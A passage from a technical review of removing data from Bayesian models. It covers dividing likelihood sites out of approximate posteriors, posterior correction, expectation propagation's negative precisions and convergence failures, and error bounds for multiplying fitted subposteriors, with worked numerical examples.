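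The banknote test shows that the success of unlearning can depend on the form of the approximation. Nguyen and colleagues used a logistic regression with five parameters to classify 1,372 banknotes as genuine or forged, then erased 412 of them at random. With Gaussian posteriors, both methods failed. The reversed divergence left the predictions about as far from the retrained model's as doing nothing would have, and the upper bound with a small threshold made them much worse. The researchers then replaced the Gaussians with normalising flows, which use a neural network to transform a simple distribution into a more flexible one. Both methods then worked with the same likelihood factor and erased data.

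For a test closer to deep learning, they trained a network on 60,000 pictures of clothing and erased 10,000 at random. They treated only the final layer's 650 weights as uncertain and kept the others fixed. With λ = 0, the reversed divergence brought the predictions closer to the retrained model's, while the upper bound moved them further away. The gain was small. On 10,000 test pictures, the cleaned model agreed with the retrained one 99.34% of the time and with the original one 99.22% of the time, a difference of 12 pictures. Erasing random examples from a large dataset changes the model so little that it hardly tests a removal method.

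The largest test used records of about 2 million flights, with 100,000 erased. The model was a sparse Gaussian process, which summarises the data through its values at 50 chosen inputs. Before removal, the divergence from the retrained posterior was 4344. With the threshold at zero, minimising the upper bound reduced the divergence to about 2630, and minimising the reversed divergence reduced it to about 455. A small positive threshold lowered these figures to 1943 and 367.

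Nguyen and colleagues describe this as reasonable performance. A fall of 90% is substantial, but the remaining 455 is still large. Spread evenly over 50 independent parameters, it corresponds to an error of more than four standard deviations in each. A model can therefore move much closer to the retrained posterior and still be in a region where that posterior has almost no probability.

### A network with 50 hidden units

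Rawat and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units on 300 noisy points from a sine wave, then erased the middle 200 points, leaving 50 on each side of a gap. The erased points mattered because a network retrained without them would be much less certain inside the gap. The experiment tested whether division would reproduce this increase in uncertainty.

They tried both the Laplace method and Nguyen and colleagues' upper bound with its adjusted likelihood. Each has one tuning constant, and the results were highly sensitive to it. A large value kept the network close to its original state. With the Laplace method, a smaller value shifted the predictions slightly and widened the uncertainty in the gap, as it should. With the upper bound, too small a value pulled the predicted curve away from one of the two retained clusters, and the resulting posterior looked nothing like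 the retrained one.

The Laplace method represented the uncertainty better, but this is one small experiment, judged by eye from plots. Rawat and colleagues also had a retrained network to compare with, which a developer won't have. Without one, a developer can't tell from either objective which value of the constant is right.

Tuning causes a further problem if it also happened during the original training. When developers choose the prior by its performance on the full dataset, the erased data influence that choice, and dividing out the likelihood of those data does not remove that influence.

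Rawat and colleagues think making the erased data as improbable as possible is too aggressive. They suggest instead maximising the entropy of the network's predictions on those data, so that the network becomes uncertain about them. This may be a better way to edit a network, but its target is no longer the retained posterior.

### Posterior correction

Plain division makes two separate mistakes, and Khan (2025), in *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction*, gives a formula that fixes both.

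The first mistake is to divide by the exact likelihood factor of the erased data. An approximate posterior contains that factor's site, not the factor itself. For example, suppose the prior is Gaussian with precision 1 and the only observation, which is to be erased, has the factor exp(−θ⁴). As in the quartic example, the full posterior is exp(−θ⁴ − 0.5θ²) and its Laplace approximation is exp(−0.5θ²). Dividing this approximation by the exact factor gives exp(θ⁴ − 0.5θ²), which is improper. But the factor has no curvature at zero, so its site has precision 0. Dividing by the site leaves exp(−0.5θ²). This is exactly the prior, which is the correct result.

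The second mistake is to leave the other sites unchanged. Khan works with variational posteriors, for which the sites have an exact definition. Let ℓᵢ be the loss on example i, which is its negative log likelihood, and let ℓ₀ be the negative log prior. For a Gaussian posterior q, the site ℓ̂ᵢ is a quadratic whose slope and curvature at the mean of q are the averages, under q, of the slope and curvature of ℓᵢ. The posterior is then exactly proportional to the product of all the terms exp(−ℓ̂ᵢ). Because the averages depend on q, every site can change when q changes.

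To erase example j, Khan looks for the distribution u that minimises

−(average of ℓ̂ⱼ) + KL( u ‖ q ) + Σ (average of ℓᵢ − ℓ̂ᵢ),

with all averages taken under u and the sum running over the prior and every retained example. The first two terms by themselves divide out the site of the erased example. The sum is the correction. It replaces each remaining site's outdated description with the true loss, and the minimum is exactly the variational posterior that retraining would give.

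The quartic example shows the effect of the correction. A variational Gaussian fitted to the full posterior has mean 0 and precision 4, higher than the Laplace precision of 1 because it accounts for the steep sides as well as the peak. The prior's site now has precision 0, and each observation's site has precision 2. Dividing out the poisoned observation gives a proper Gaussian with mean 1 and precision 2, whereas retraining would give mean 0.72 and precision 6.9.

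The division reduces the divergence from the retrained fit from 1.86 to 0.88. Neither of Nguyen and colleagues' objectives can improve on this with the threshold at zero, because the quotient is already a Gaussian and minimizes both. The remaining error comes from the prior's site, whose precision should have risen from 0 to 4.9.

Correcting it takes more than one step. Recomputing the prior's site at the new distribution gives a total precision of 17, which is far too high. This moves the posterior, which changes the site again, and the total precision oscillates before settling at 6.9.

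In linear regression with Gaussian noise, each loss is quadratic, so it equals its site. The corrections are all zero, which is why subtraction was exact in the first section. Khan also shows that several familiar methods differ only in how they treat the corrections. Nickl and colleagues' memory-perturbation equation ignores them. The influence function approximates them using the curvature of each loss at the old weights, so Khan expects it to be more accurate than methods that ignore them.

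### When the retained data are gone

The sum in posterior correction includes the loss on every retained example, so calculating it in full means going back over the whole retained dataset. This takes much of the computation that retraining would. Posterior correction therefore lacks the advantage that Bayes' rule seemed to offer, which was removing data using only the posterior and the erased data.

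If those data no longer exist, only part of the calculation is possible. We can still compute the erased example's site, which depends only on q and that example, and the prior's correction, because the prior is a known formula. That would be enough for the quartic example, where the prior caused the whole problem. But in a network trained on millions of examples, the retained data's sites usually matter far more than the prior's, and nobody can refit them without the data.

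A more flexible posterior reduces the corrections, but a full covariance matrix is too large to compute for a big network. Khan proposes keeping a small memory of past examples. For a network, the correction for each example has two parts. The first measures how much the new model's prediction differs from the old model's, and the second is the old model's error on that example multiplied by how far the network departs from a linear approximation. The memory should therefore keep both the inputs and the labels of examples that the old model fitted badly. For the others, it may be enough to keep only the inputs and compare the two models' predictions on them.

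Developers must decide during training what to keep, before anyone knows which data will prove harmful. Khan leaves open how to make this choice. A memory that represents ordinary data well may contain nothing like the situation in which a poisoned model misbehaves.

### Shifting sampled posteriors

Markov chain Monte Carlo represents a posterior as a list of samples, so there is no formula to divide. Fu, He and Tao (2022), in *Knowledge Removal in Sampling-Based Bayesian Inference*, remove data by shifting every sample by the same vector. They choose the vector that brings the shifted distribution as close as possible to the retained posterior, and estimate this vector with an influence function that averages slopes and curvatures over the samples.

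In the five-observation example, this moves the mean from 2.5 to 1.08 (the correct value is 0.8) and leaves the precision at 6 instead of 5. The divergence from the retained posterior falls from about 7.2 to 0.2. Because the method only shifts samples, it can't produce an improper distribution, but it also can't change the distribution's shape. In the quartic example, the samples would stay symmetric around their mean, although the true retained posterior is lopsided.

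Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a shift can't recover the retained posterior exactly. They prove that their estimate of the best shift has an error of order (erased examples / all examples)², which is small only if the erased examples are a small fraction of the total. The proof assumes that the average loss curves upwards in every direction near the solution. An earlier version, *Bayesian Inference Forgetting* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2021), applies the same kind of step to the parameters of a variational posterior, under similar assumptions. Both versions use the curvature of the loss on the full dataset, so they require either the retained data or a stored copy of that curvature.

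The 2022 tests used a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Fu and colleagues erased all 5,000 training pictures of one class. The original model misclassified 19% of those pictures, and a retrained model misclassified all of them. After the shift, the error rate was 74%, about two thirds of the way to the retrained result. Yet their estimate of the divergence from the retrained posterior fell by only about 0.5%.

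### Dividing predictions

A language model's developer can work with the probabilities that the model gives to different answers instead of the posterior over its parameters. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) defines the erased data's contribution to an answer as the log probability that the full model gives that answer, minus the log probability that a model trained only on the retained data would give it. Subtracting this contribution from the full model's log probability and rescaling recovers the retained model's probabilities exactly.

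This reverses the difficulty, because anyone running the full model can read off its exact probabilities, but the divisor is unknown. If a poisoned model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.9 and a retrained model would give it with probability 0.1, the correct divisor is 9, but calculating it requires already knowing the 0.1. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* therefore estimates the contribution separately for each prompt and answer, and the quality of the removal depends on that estimate.

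## Negative variances and non-convergence in expectation propagation

Statisticians divided factors out of approximate posteriors long before unlearning data was a concern. Expectation propagation, an algorithm that fits a simple distribution to a complicated posterior, does this at every step. Minka presented it in *Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2013, first published in 2001) as a unification of two older methods. On Gaussian mixture models, it clearly outperformed the Laplace approximation, variational inference and sampling methods that used a similar amount of computation. Its users have since documented how the divisions go wrong and what can be done about it.

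### One update, step by step

The algorithm keeps one site for each likelihood factor, and its approximate posterior is the prior multiplied by all the sites. Usually every site is Gaussian and starts out flat, with precision zero. A prior that is already Gaussian needs no site. The algorithm visits the factors in turn, and Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2018), in *Expectation propagation as a way of life*, break each visit into these steps:

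1. Divide the factor's site out of the approximate posterior. The quotient is the cavity distribution, which represents the prior and all the other data.
2. Multiply the cavity by the true likelihood factor. The product is the tilted distribution, which is usually not Gaussian.
3. Find the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the tilted distribution. This is called moment matching, and it gives the Gaussian with the smallest KL divergence measured from the tilted distribution. It becomes the new approximate posterior.
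4. Divide the new approximate posterior by the cavity. The quotient is the factor's new site.

The visits continue until the sites stop changing. For Gaussians, both divisions are subtractions:

cavity precision = total precision − old site's precision

new site's precision = 1 / (variance of the tilted distribution) − cavity precision

Step 1 produces the cavity, which *Expectation Propagation for Neural Networks with Sparsity-promoting Priors* (Jylänki, Nummenmaa and Vehtari, 2013) describes as an approximate posterior with one observation left out. This is what someone unlearning that observation wants.

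Steps 2 and 3 fit each site in the region where the cavity puts most of its probability, so each site depends on the other data present when it was fitted.

### How a site gets a negative precision

A new site has negative precision whenever the tilted distribution is wider than the cavity, which happens when an observation increases the model's uncertainty.

In the five-observation example, the prior and the four clean observations give a Gaussian with mean 0.8 and precision 5. We use this as the cavity and replace the poisoned reading of 11 with a milder one of 4. We also assume that a reading has a 0.9 probability of being genuine, with precision 1, and a 0.1 probability of being junk that is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range 20 units wide. A reading of 4 then has a 52% chance of being junk. A genuine reading would raise the mean to 1.33, while junk would leave it at 0.8. The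 tilted distribution mixes these two possibilities, so its variance is 0.255, compared with 0.2 for the cavity. Its precision is therefore 3.92, and the new site has precision 3.92 − 5 = −1.08.

The negative variance correctly reflects that the reading made θ less certain. A site approximates a likelihood factor, which is not a probability distribution over θ and doesn't need a finite integral. Vehtari and colleagues therefore allow improper sites, but they require the approximate posterior to be proper because it is the algorithm's output. They also require the tilted distribution to be proper because step 3 needs its mean and variance.

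An improper cavity is sometimes harmless in expectation propagation. If the true factor falls off quickly enough in the tails, multiplying by it in step 2 gives a proper tilted distribution, and the update can go ahead. Deletion has no step 2, so the cavity is the final answer and has to be proper.

In *Bayesian Inference for Spatio-temporal Spike-and-Slab Priors*, Andersen, Vehtari and colleagues (2015) encountered negative variances in models where each coefficient is either exactly zero or drawn from a Gaussian. They say these variances arise naturally from the site updates, but warn that they can destabilise the algorithm, stop it converging and produce a posterior covariance matrix that no Gaussian can have.

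### Why log-concave factors are safe

A function is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upwards. Gaussian and logistic regression likelihoods are log-concave. Vehtari and colleagues report that expectation propagation has worked well in many applications with log-concave factors when it starts from the prior.

Negative precision can't arise in these models. Let the cavity have mean m and variance v, and let Z(m) be the total of the cavity multiplied by the true factor. Differentiating log Z twice gives

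variance of the tilted distribution = v + v² × (second derivative of log Z with respect to m).

As a function of m, Z is the true factor convolved with a Gaussian. This convolution preserves log-concavity, so if the factor is log-concave, the second derivative of log Z is never positive. The tilted distribution's variance therefore never exceeds the cavity's, and every new site has a precision of zero or more.

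If the prior is a proper Gaussian and no site has negative precision, dividing out any set of sites leaves at least the prior's precision in every direction. This guarantee applies to a logistic-regression head trained on a frozen network, but not to the network itself, because a likelihood is generally not log-concave in the weights once there is a hidden layer. In the example above, the allowance for junk readings, which was meant to protect the model from bad data, also broke log-concavity.

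### Removing A and removing B

Suppose the prior for θ has mean 0 and precision 0.2. Observation B is an ordinary Gaussian reading of 0 with precision 0.8. Observation A measures the size of θ but not its sign. Its reading is 2.45, so its likelihood factor has two peaks, each with precision 1:

exp(−(θ − 2.45)²/2) + exp(−(θ + 2.45)²/2).

The cavity for A consists of the prior and B, and has precision 1. Multiplying the cavity by A's factor gives a tilted distribution with two peaks, near −1.22 and 1.22. Its variance is 2, so its precision is 0.5, and A's site has precision 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

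| What remains | Calculation | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A removed | 0.2 + 0.8 | 1.0 |
| B removed | 0.2 − 0.5 | −0.3 |
| A and B removed | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Removing A gives exactly the right answer, but removing B gives an improper function, even though B is the simpler observation and its site matches its likelihood factor perfectly. If A's site had a precision of −0.1 instead of −0.5, the total precision would have been 0.9, and removing B would have left a proper Gaussian with precision 0.1. Whether B can be removed therefore depends on how the algorithm approximated A, so examining B alone would not reveal the problem.

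The algorithm fitted A's site while B was holding θ near zero. A tilted distribution always has positive precision, so a new site's precision is always greater than minus the cavity's. Without B, the cavity for A would be the prior, with precision 0.2, so A's site would have a precision above −0.2, and the stored value of −0.5 would be impossible in a model trained without B.

Updating A's site once more corrects the result. Dividing A's old site out of the improper result gives a precision of −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, which returns us to the prior. Multiplying by A's true factor gives a distribution with two humps, near −2.04 and 2.04, and a variance of 5. The new total precision is therefore 0.2, which matches the true retained posterior, and A's new site has precision 0. This update needs A's true likelihood factor, so, like posterior correction, it is possible only if someone has kept the retained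 data.

The junk-reading model can fail in the same way. Its total precision is 3.92, and the four clean observations contribute 4. If the people behind those observations withdrew their consent, dividing the observations out would leave a precision of −0.08. The doubtful reading would therefore prevent the deletion, even though it was not part of the data being deleted.

### When the updates do not settle

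Changing one site changes the cavity distribution for every other site, so the algorithm has to visit the factors repeatedly. Convergence is not guaranteed in general.

In *Expectation propagation for approximate inference in dynamic Bayesian networks* (2013, first published in 2002), Heskes and Zoeter measured how often expectation propagation fails. They generated random switching systems, in which a hidden state follows one of several linear rules and sometimes switches between them. The systems were small enough to compare the approximation with essentially exact answers. In most cases the algorithm converged within a few rounds. Occasionally it entered a limit cycle, repeating the same sequence of wrong answers indefinitely. One typical cycle was eight rounds long.

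Expectation propagation can also fail to converge for reasons specific to neural networks. Jylänki and colleagues used it to train networks with one hidden layer. Reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a hidden unit left the network's predictions unchanged, so the estimates could fluctuate between small positive and negative values. The researchers prevented this by allowing only positive output weights. They also expect oscillation when the moments in step 3 are inaccurate, or when a single Gaussian poorly matches a posterior with several peaks.

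Dehaene and Barthelmé (2015), in *Expectation Propagation in the large-data limit*, proved that expectation propagation's approximation becomes exact as the amount of data grows, provided that each likelihood factor contributes little and the posterior is almost Gaussian. They also proved that in this limit the updates behave like Newton's method, which finds the lowest point of a curve by fitting a parabola at the current position and moving to the parabola's minimum. Like Newton's method, expectation propagation can diverge from a poor starting point.

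Newton's method can diverge even when no precision is negative. The curve √(1 + θ²) never bends downwards and has its lowest point at zero, and each Newton step on it moves from θ to −θ³. Starting at 0.5, the steps go to −0.125 and then 0.002. Starting at 1.5, they overshoot zero by more each time, going to −3.4, then 38, then about −57,000.

The large-data result applies to the fit to the full posterior, and doesn't guarantee that the fit will still be good after a deletion. In the linear model with a trigger phrase, removing the poisoned examples leaves only the prior in the trigger's direction, so no large-data limit applies there.

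Failure to converge is also an imperfect sign of a bad approximation. Some researchers had suggested that there is no point in forcing convergence when the plain algorithm fails, because the answer would be inaccurate anyway. Heskes and Zoeter tested this by pairing each difficult system with an easy one of the same structure. The easy systems usually had smaller errors, but the two groups overlapped considerably. In almost every system, the converged answer was better than the one after a single forward pass.

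Even when expectation propagation converges, its approximation can be inaccurate. Vehtari and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 1,280 simulated observations in 64 groups, splitting the data across anywhere from 2 to 64 sites. With 64 sites, the algorithm estimated the means well but systematically underestimated the variances.

### Repairs and what they cost

The most common repair is damping, which moves a site only part of the way to its new value:

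new site = (old site)^(1−δ) × (proposed site)^δ,

where δ is between 0 and 1. For Gaussians, the site's precision moves a fraction δ of the distance. With δ = 0.5, A's site would go from 0 to −0.25, then to −0.375, and on towards −0.5. Damping changes the route but not the destination, so it can't make B removable. With a δ of 0.5, almost all of Heskes and Zoeter's limit cycles disappeared.

Damping slows the algorithm. One rule sets δ to one divided by the number of sites, which Vehtari and colleagues consider intolerably slow when there are many sites. They had good results starting δ at 0.5 and gradually lowering it to the value given by that rule. Jylänki and colleagues found that a δ of 0.5 to 0.8 was sufficient for the hidden units when they updated the posterior after every site, but they often needed a δ below 0.5 when they updated it only after a full round. Hernández-Lobato, Gelbart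 and colleagues (2015) automated the choice of δ in *Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*. They start with no damping and lower δ by 1% each round. If a covariance matrix becomes invalid, they halve δ and repeat the round.

A simpler repair is to skip any update that would produce an invalid matrix and hope that later rounds resolve the problem. The skipped site stays out of date until they do. If the algorithm always skipped A, A's site would remain flat and the posterior would have a variance of 1 instead of the correct value of 2.

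Other methods change the matrix itself. If a precision matrix has the values 1.0 and −0.3 along its two main directions, one method replaces only the negative value with a small positive number, such as 0.01. Another adds the same amount, here 0.31, to both values, giving 1.31 and 0.01. Vehtari and colleagues regard the first as more conservative, though it takes more computation and can introduce numerical errors. The second takes less computation but also changes directions whose values were already positive. They advise against modifying a matrix that has large negative values.

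Andersen and colleagues replace a negative site variance with a very large positive one, either 100 or 1,000,000 depending on the type of site, which makes the site almost flat. This would change A's precision from −0.5 to nearly 0, and removing B would then leave a precision of about 0.2, which is proper and, in this case, correct. But the model would have been wrong before the removal, with a variance of about 1 instead of 2. Vehtari and colleagues make the same objection to any rule that keeps all sites positive, because such a rule discards information, although it helps convergence.

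Jylänki and colleagues also tried removing only a fraction of each site and putting back the same fraction of the true factor. Their hardest updates involved observations that conflicted with the cavity's prediction, where the tilted distribution often had several peaks and the matching Gaussian was very wide. Removing 40% to 70% of the site made these updates more stable, but the network overfitted more easily, so they chose to remove 95%. In the A-and-B example, removing half of B leaves a precision of 0.1, and removing more than 62.5% leaves an improper function.

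When damping fails, double-loop algorithms still converge. Heskes and Zoeter built one around the Bethe free energy, whose stationary points are the fixed points of expectation propagation. The free energy may have several minima, so they replace the part that causes this with a linear bound. An inner loop solves the easier problem exactly, and an outer loop then resets the bound. The free energy never rises between rounds, so the process reaches a local minimum.

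The double loop usually took much longer than damping, but it was the only method that worked on one system, where considerable damping had no effect. Ordinary expectation propagation moved away from the double loop's solution even when the researchers started it there, no matter how small the steps were.

### When the division is the last step

After each division, expectation propagation multiplies the true factor back in and uses the result to update one site. It visits every site many times, so later rounds can revise a site that was updated from an inaccurate cavity. A one-off deletion keeps the cavity as its final result, so no later round can correct an error in it.

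Negative precision and outdated sites are therefore more serious problems in unlearning than in expectation propagation. Outdated sites can make the result wrong even when it is a proper distribution. This is likely with poisoned data, because an attacker chooses them to pull the model away from what it would learn from the clean data alone.

A deletion is a single subtraction with no loop, so it can't enter a limit cycle or diverge. But if the original fit was cycling when someone stopped it, the stored sites depend on when it stopped, and so does the result of dividing any of them out. Refitting the retained sites after the deletion restarts the loop, possibly from a poor starting point if the poisoned data had moved the posterior far. Restarting from the prior is slower but avoids that starting point.

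Most of the repairs are no longer justified either. A damped deletion removes only part of the data's contribution. In the five-observation example, removing half the contribution of the poisoned reading of 11 gives a mean of 1.73, and with no further rounds the mean stays there instead of reaching 0.8. Skipping an invalid deletion leaves the data in the model, though at least that failure is obvious.

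Forcing the precision to be positive is more dangerous because the result looks plausible but depends on an arbitrary replacement value. Suppose a deletion leaves a precision of −0.3 and a precision-weighted mean of 0.3. Replacing the precision with 0.01 gives the cleaned model a mean of 30, while replacing it with 0.1 gives a mean of 3.

Deleting an example also requires dividing out its own site, and some versions of the algorithm don't store individual sites. Storing a site for every example takes a lot of memory, so Vehtari and colleagues describe a variant in which all the likelihood factors share one average site. This variant is almost as accurate as the original for some applications, but dividing out the average site removes an average example, regardless of which example someone asked to erase. In the five-observation example, the average site has precision 1 and mean 3. Dividing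 it out moves the posterior mean only from 2.5 to 2.4, so nearly all of the poison's effect remains.

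## How errors grow when fitted posteriors are multiplied or divided

When a dataset is too large for one computer, statisticians often split it, fit a posterior to each part and multiply the results. These methods usually multiply only once, so unlike in expectation propagation, no later step corrects a poor fit. The same is true of a one-off deletion. Researchers have studied errors in these products much more closely than errors in quotients, and much of what they found also applies to division.

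### Splitting, fitting and multiplying

Neiswanger, Wang and Xing (2013), in *Asymptotically Exact, Embarrassingly Parallel MCMC*, divide the data into M parts and define a subposterior for each:

p_m(θ) ∝ p(θ)^(1/M) × p(x_m | θ),

where x_m is the data in part m. Each subposterior contains a fraction 1/M of the prior, so the product of all M contains the whole prior once and every likelihood factor once. That product is the full posterior, and the identity is exact if the parts are independent given θ. The errors come in because each computer returns only a list of samples from its subposterior, and there is no direct way to multiply lists of samples.

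The simplest solution is to fit a Gaussian to each list, then add the precisions and the precision-weighted means. This Gaussian product is fast, and it relies on the fact that posteriors tend to become Gaussian as data accumulate. If the subposteriors are not Gaussian, the result stays biased no matter how many samples each computer draws.

Consensus Monte Carlo takes one sample from each subposterior and averages them, giving more weight to subposteriors with a smaller covariance. Pagani, Johansen and Roberts (2026), in *Approximate Bayesian Fusion*, note that this method is exact for Gaussian subposteriors with known covariances, but the error can be arbitrarily large in other cases. For example, if two subposteriors each have equal narrow peaks at −1 and 1, half of the averaged samples will land near 0, where neither subposterior has much probability.

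Neiswanger and colleagues' kernel product makes no Gaussian assumption. It replaces every sample with a narrow Gaussian bump, so a part with T samples becomes a sum of T bumps, and the product of M parts is a sum of T^M bumps. A further sampler then chooses among them. Neiswanger and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of this product is at most

c / T^(2β/(2β + d)),

where d is the number of parameters, β measures how smooth the subposteriors are, and c is a constant. The proof requires every subposterior to be bounded and to have smoothness β, and the bumps must narrow at a set rate as T grows. The guarantee weakens quickly with more parameters. With β = 2, halving the bound takes 2.4 times as many samples for one parameter and about 11,600 times as many for 50. The constant also matters, because the bounds grow exponentially with the number of parts, as Nemeth and Sherlock (2017),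 in *Merging MCMC Subposteriors through Gaussian-Process Approximations*, point out.

A semiparametric version multiplies a fitted Gaussian by a kernel correction, and it also becomes exact as the number of samples grows. In Neiswanger and colleagues' tests on logistic regression, the biased Gaussian product performed best as the number of parameters grew, with the semiparametric version close behind. On a posterior with ten peaks, the semiparametric version did better than the Gaussian product, which could not represent the peaks.

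Pagani and colleagues reduce the error by using more computation. They draw one sample from each subposterior, then move the samples along random paths that are pulled together to meet at a common point. They weight each set of paths so that the meeting points follow the full posterior. Computing the weights exactly takes a lot of computation, so they approximate them in steps of length Δ. They prove that the error from this approximation is at most a constant times √Δ, provided that a function built from the slope and curvature of each log subposterior has a lower bound and never changes too steeply.

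They compared this method with consensus Monte Carlo using total variation distance, averaged over the parameters. This distance is half the area between two density curves, so it is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. On a logistic regression with 327,346 flights split into 64 parts, the consensus error levelled off at about 0.07, and the new method reached about 0.025. On a model of hard-drive failures split into 16 parts, the consensus error stayed between 0.40 and 0.43, whether each part supplied 1,000 samples or 30,000. The new method reached 0.03 in about a minute. One family of drives had only 17 failures, about one per part, which left the subposteriors far from Gaussian. The hard-drive model also violates the theorem's lower-bound condition, so the proof does not explain why the method worked there, and longer steps did produce a bias.

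### Published bounds on the error of a product

The most direct bounds come from Wang, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *Parallelizing MCMC with Random Partition Trees*, who fit each subposterior with a histogram. Let ε be the average error of the m fitted parts, measured as the whole area between the true and fitted densities. With high probability, the error of their product is at most

(2/Z) × m × (2D)^(m−1) × ε.

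Here D is the highest density reached by any posterior computed from a subset of the parts, and Z is the integral of the unnormalized product of the true subposteriors. The theorem assumes that the parameters lie in a unit cube, the densities have continuous derivatives, and there are enough samples for the number of histogram blocks.

The bound grows exponentially with the number of parts. With D = 2, Z = 1 and ten parts, it is about 5.2 million times ε. Even when ε is one in a million, the bound is about 5.2, which is uninformative because the area between two densities can never exceed 2.

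Multiplying the parts in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, gives a better bound:

(4CD)^(log₂ m + 1) × ε,

where C compares the totals of smaller products with those of the larger products they form. With C = 1, the multiplier for ten parts falls to 8,000. These are worst cases, and Wang and colleagues combined 50 parts in pairs on real data with good predictive accuracy. The bounds still show that a small error in each part does not guarantee a small error in the product.

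Buchholz, Ahfock and Richardson (2019), in *Distributed Computation for Marginal Likelihood based Model Choice*, reach a similar conclusion for Gaussian fits. They bound the error in the total of the product, which they need for comparing models. For n observations in S parts, the bound is of order

S^(3/2) × A^(S−1) / √n,

where A is an upper limit on the height of the subposteriors and of their Gaussian fits. The assumption behind it is that each part's total variation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. For the error to vanish, the number of parts must grow more slowly than log(n)/2, which is only about 7 for a million observations (though this is a condition on growth rates and sets no exact limit). Buchholz and colleagues call the result rather pessimistic. It does show that giving every part more data is not enough if the number of parts grows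 too fast.

Both sets of bounds start from errors in probability, which can be tiny where the density is tiny, even though a product may depend on the density in those regions. Errors in the log density are more informative. *Error bounds for some approximate posterior measures in Bayesian inference* (2019) bounds the distance between a true and an approximate posterior by the overall size of the error in the log likelihood.

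### Lost modes, wrong models and thin tails

de Souza, Mesquita and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel MCMC Without Embarrassing Failures*, identify three ways in which multiplying subposteriors goes badly wrong. They tested each on artificial data, with 1,000 observations in ten parts. The table gives the average total variation distance from the true posterior.

| Method | Four modes | Heavy tails | Rare events |
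|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian product | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Kernel product | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Semiparametric product | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Partition trees | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Gaussian processes | 0.93 | 0.015 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian processes, reweighted | 0.87 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| Parallel active inference | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| Parallel active inference, reweighted | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.009 |

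A mode is a separate peak of the posterior, and a sampler can get stuck on one and never visit another. If the fit to a single part gives a mode almost no probability, the product does too, however well the other parts represent it. Suppose that each of K parts misses the mode with probability ε, independently of the others. The mode survives with probability (1 − ε)^K, so the product loses it with probability

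1 − (1 − ε)^K.

For ε = 0.05 and K = 20, the probability of losing the mode, 1 − (1 − ε)^K, is 64%. (The paper prints (1 − ε)^K for this probability, but that is the probability of keeping the mode, 36% here.) In a typical run of the four-mode test, every method except de Souza and colleagues' own missed at least one mode completely.

A fitted model can also assign high probability where the true subposterior has little. For example, a single Gaussian fitted to two distant peaks has its centre in the empty space between them. More flexible models can make this error for a different reason. Nemeth and Sherlock fit each log subposterior with a Gaussian process, which draws a smooth curve through known values and reports its uncertainty elsewhere. Far from the samples, the curve returns to a default shape, and de Souza and colleagues show an example in which this creates a peak that the true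 subposterior doesn't have.

The third failure occurs when the product is concentrated in the tails of the subposteriors, where each has few samples. For example, if two Gaussian subposteriors have standard deviation 1 and are centred at −3 and 3, their product peaks at 0, but only about 13 of every 10,000 samples from each lie at 0 or beyond. In the rare-events test, two of three outcomes had a probability of only 1 in 1,000, so some parts of the data contained no examples of them and the subposteriors differed widely. The kernel product's error was 0.43.

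Reweighting can correct some of this error. Nemeth and Sherlock draw samples from the fitted product, send them back to every part, and compute each part's true density at those points. Weights based on these densities then correct the product. In the rare-events test, this reduced the Gaussian-process error from 0.16 to 0.011. But reweighting can't add samples where the fitted product has none, and it helped very little in the four-mode test. Nemeth and Sherlock found the same limit in a related method, which samples from a distribution based on the consensus approximation. It fitted a banana-shaped posterior poorly because the samples didn't follow the bend.

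De Souza and colleagues' remedy, parallel active inference, refines the fitted posteriors before multiplying them. It shares selected samples among the parts, so that a part that missed a mode receives samples from that region. It then computes each part's true density where the fitted curve is most uncertain. Sharing samples alone recovered the missing modes but produced a false peak, which the extra density evaluations removed. The method needs the data from every part, and most methods of this kind work for only about ten parameters, far fewer than even a small neural network has.

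### Counting the prior once

Using a fraction of the prior in each part can also cause problems. Vehtari and colleagues warn that p(θ)^(1/K) may be too weak to stabilise the separate fits, which is one of the main purposes of a prior. In Pagani and colleagues' flight data, 41 of the 64 parts had no flights by one of the airlines, so only the prior determined that airline's coefficient in those parts. Splitting the prior 64 ways had raised its variance from 1 to 64. A fraction of a proper prior may also be improper. The Cauchy distribution, a common heavy-tailed prior, becomes improper when split between just two parts.

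If every part uses the full prior instead, the product contains the prior K times. Dividing by p(θ)^(K−1) removes the extra copies, but Vehtari and colleagues caution that this can make the computation unstable. Suppose there are 20 parts, the prior has precision 1, and each part's data add 0.05. The product has precision 21, and removing 19 copies of the prior leaves the correct value of 2. If the fits underestimate every precision by 5%, the product has precision 19.95 and the division leaves 0.95, less than half the correct value. If they underestimate by 10%, the division leaves −0.1, which is invalid because a precision must be positive.

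Someone deleting data can make the same mistake in reverse, by removing the prior along with the data. In the five-observation example, fitting a posterior to the poisoned reading alone, with the usual prior, gives precision 2 and mean 5.5. Dividing the full posterior by this distribution gives precision 4 and mean 1, instead of precision 5 and mean 0.8. The divisor must be the likelihood factor alone, or the prior must be multiplied back in.

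### What changes for division

All the published bounds above are for products. The division results in the rest of this section are calculations from the rules for logarithms and Gaussians, not findings from the literature.

The log error of a fit is the log of the fitted density minus the log of the true density. A product's log error is the sum of its parts' log errors. A quotient's log error is the numerator's minus the divisor's, so their sizes add when they have opposite signs. If every part's log error is at most δ in size everywhere, then after rescaling, a product of K parts is wrong by a factor of at most exp(2Kδ), and a quotient of two fitted distributions by at most exp(4δ). With δ = 0.01, the maximum error is about 49% for a product of 20 parts and 4% for the quotient.

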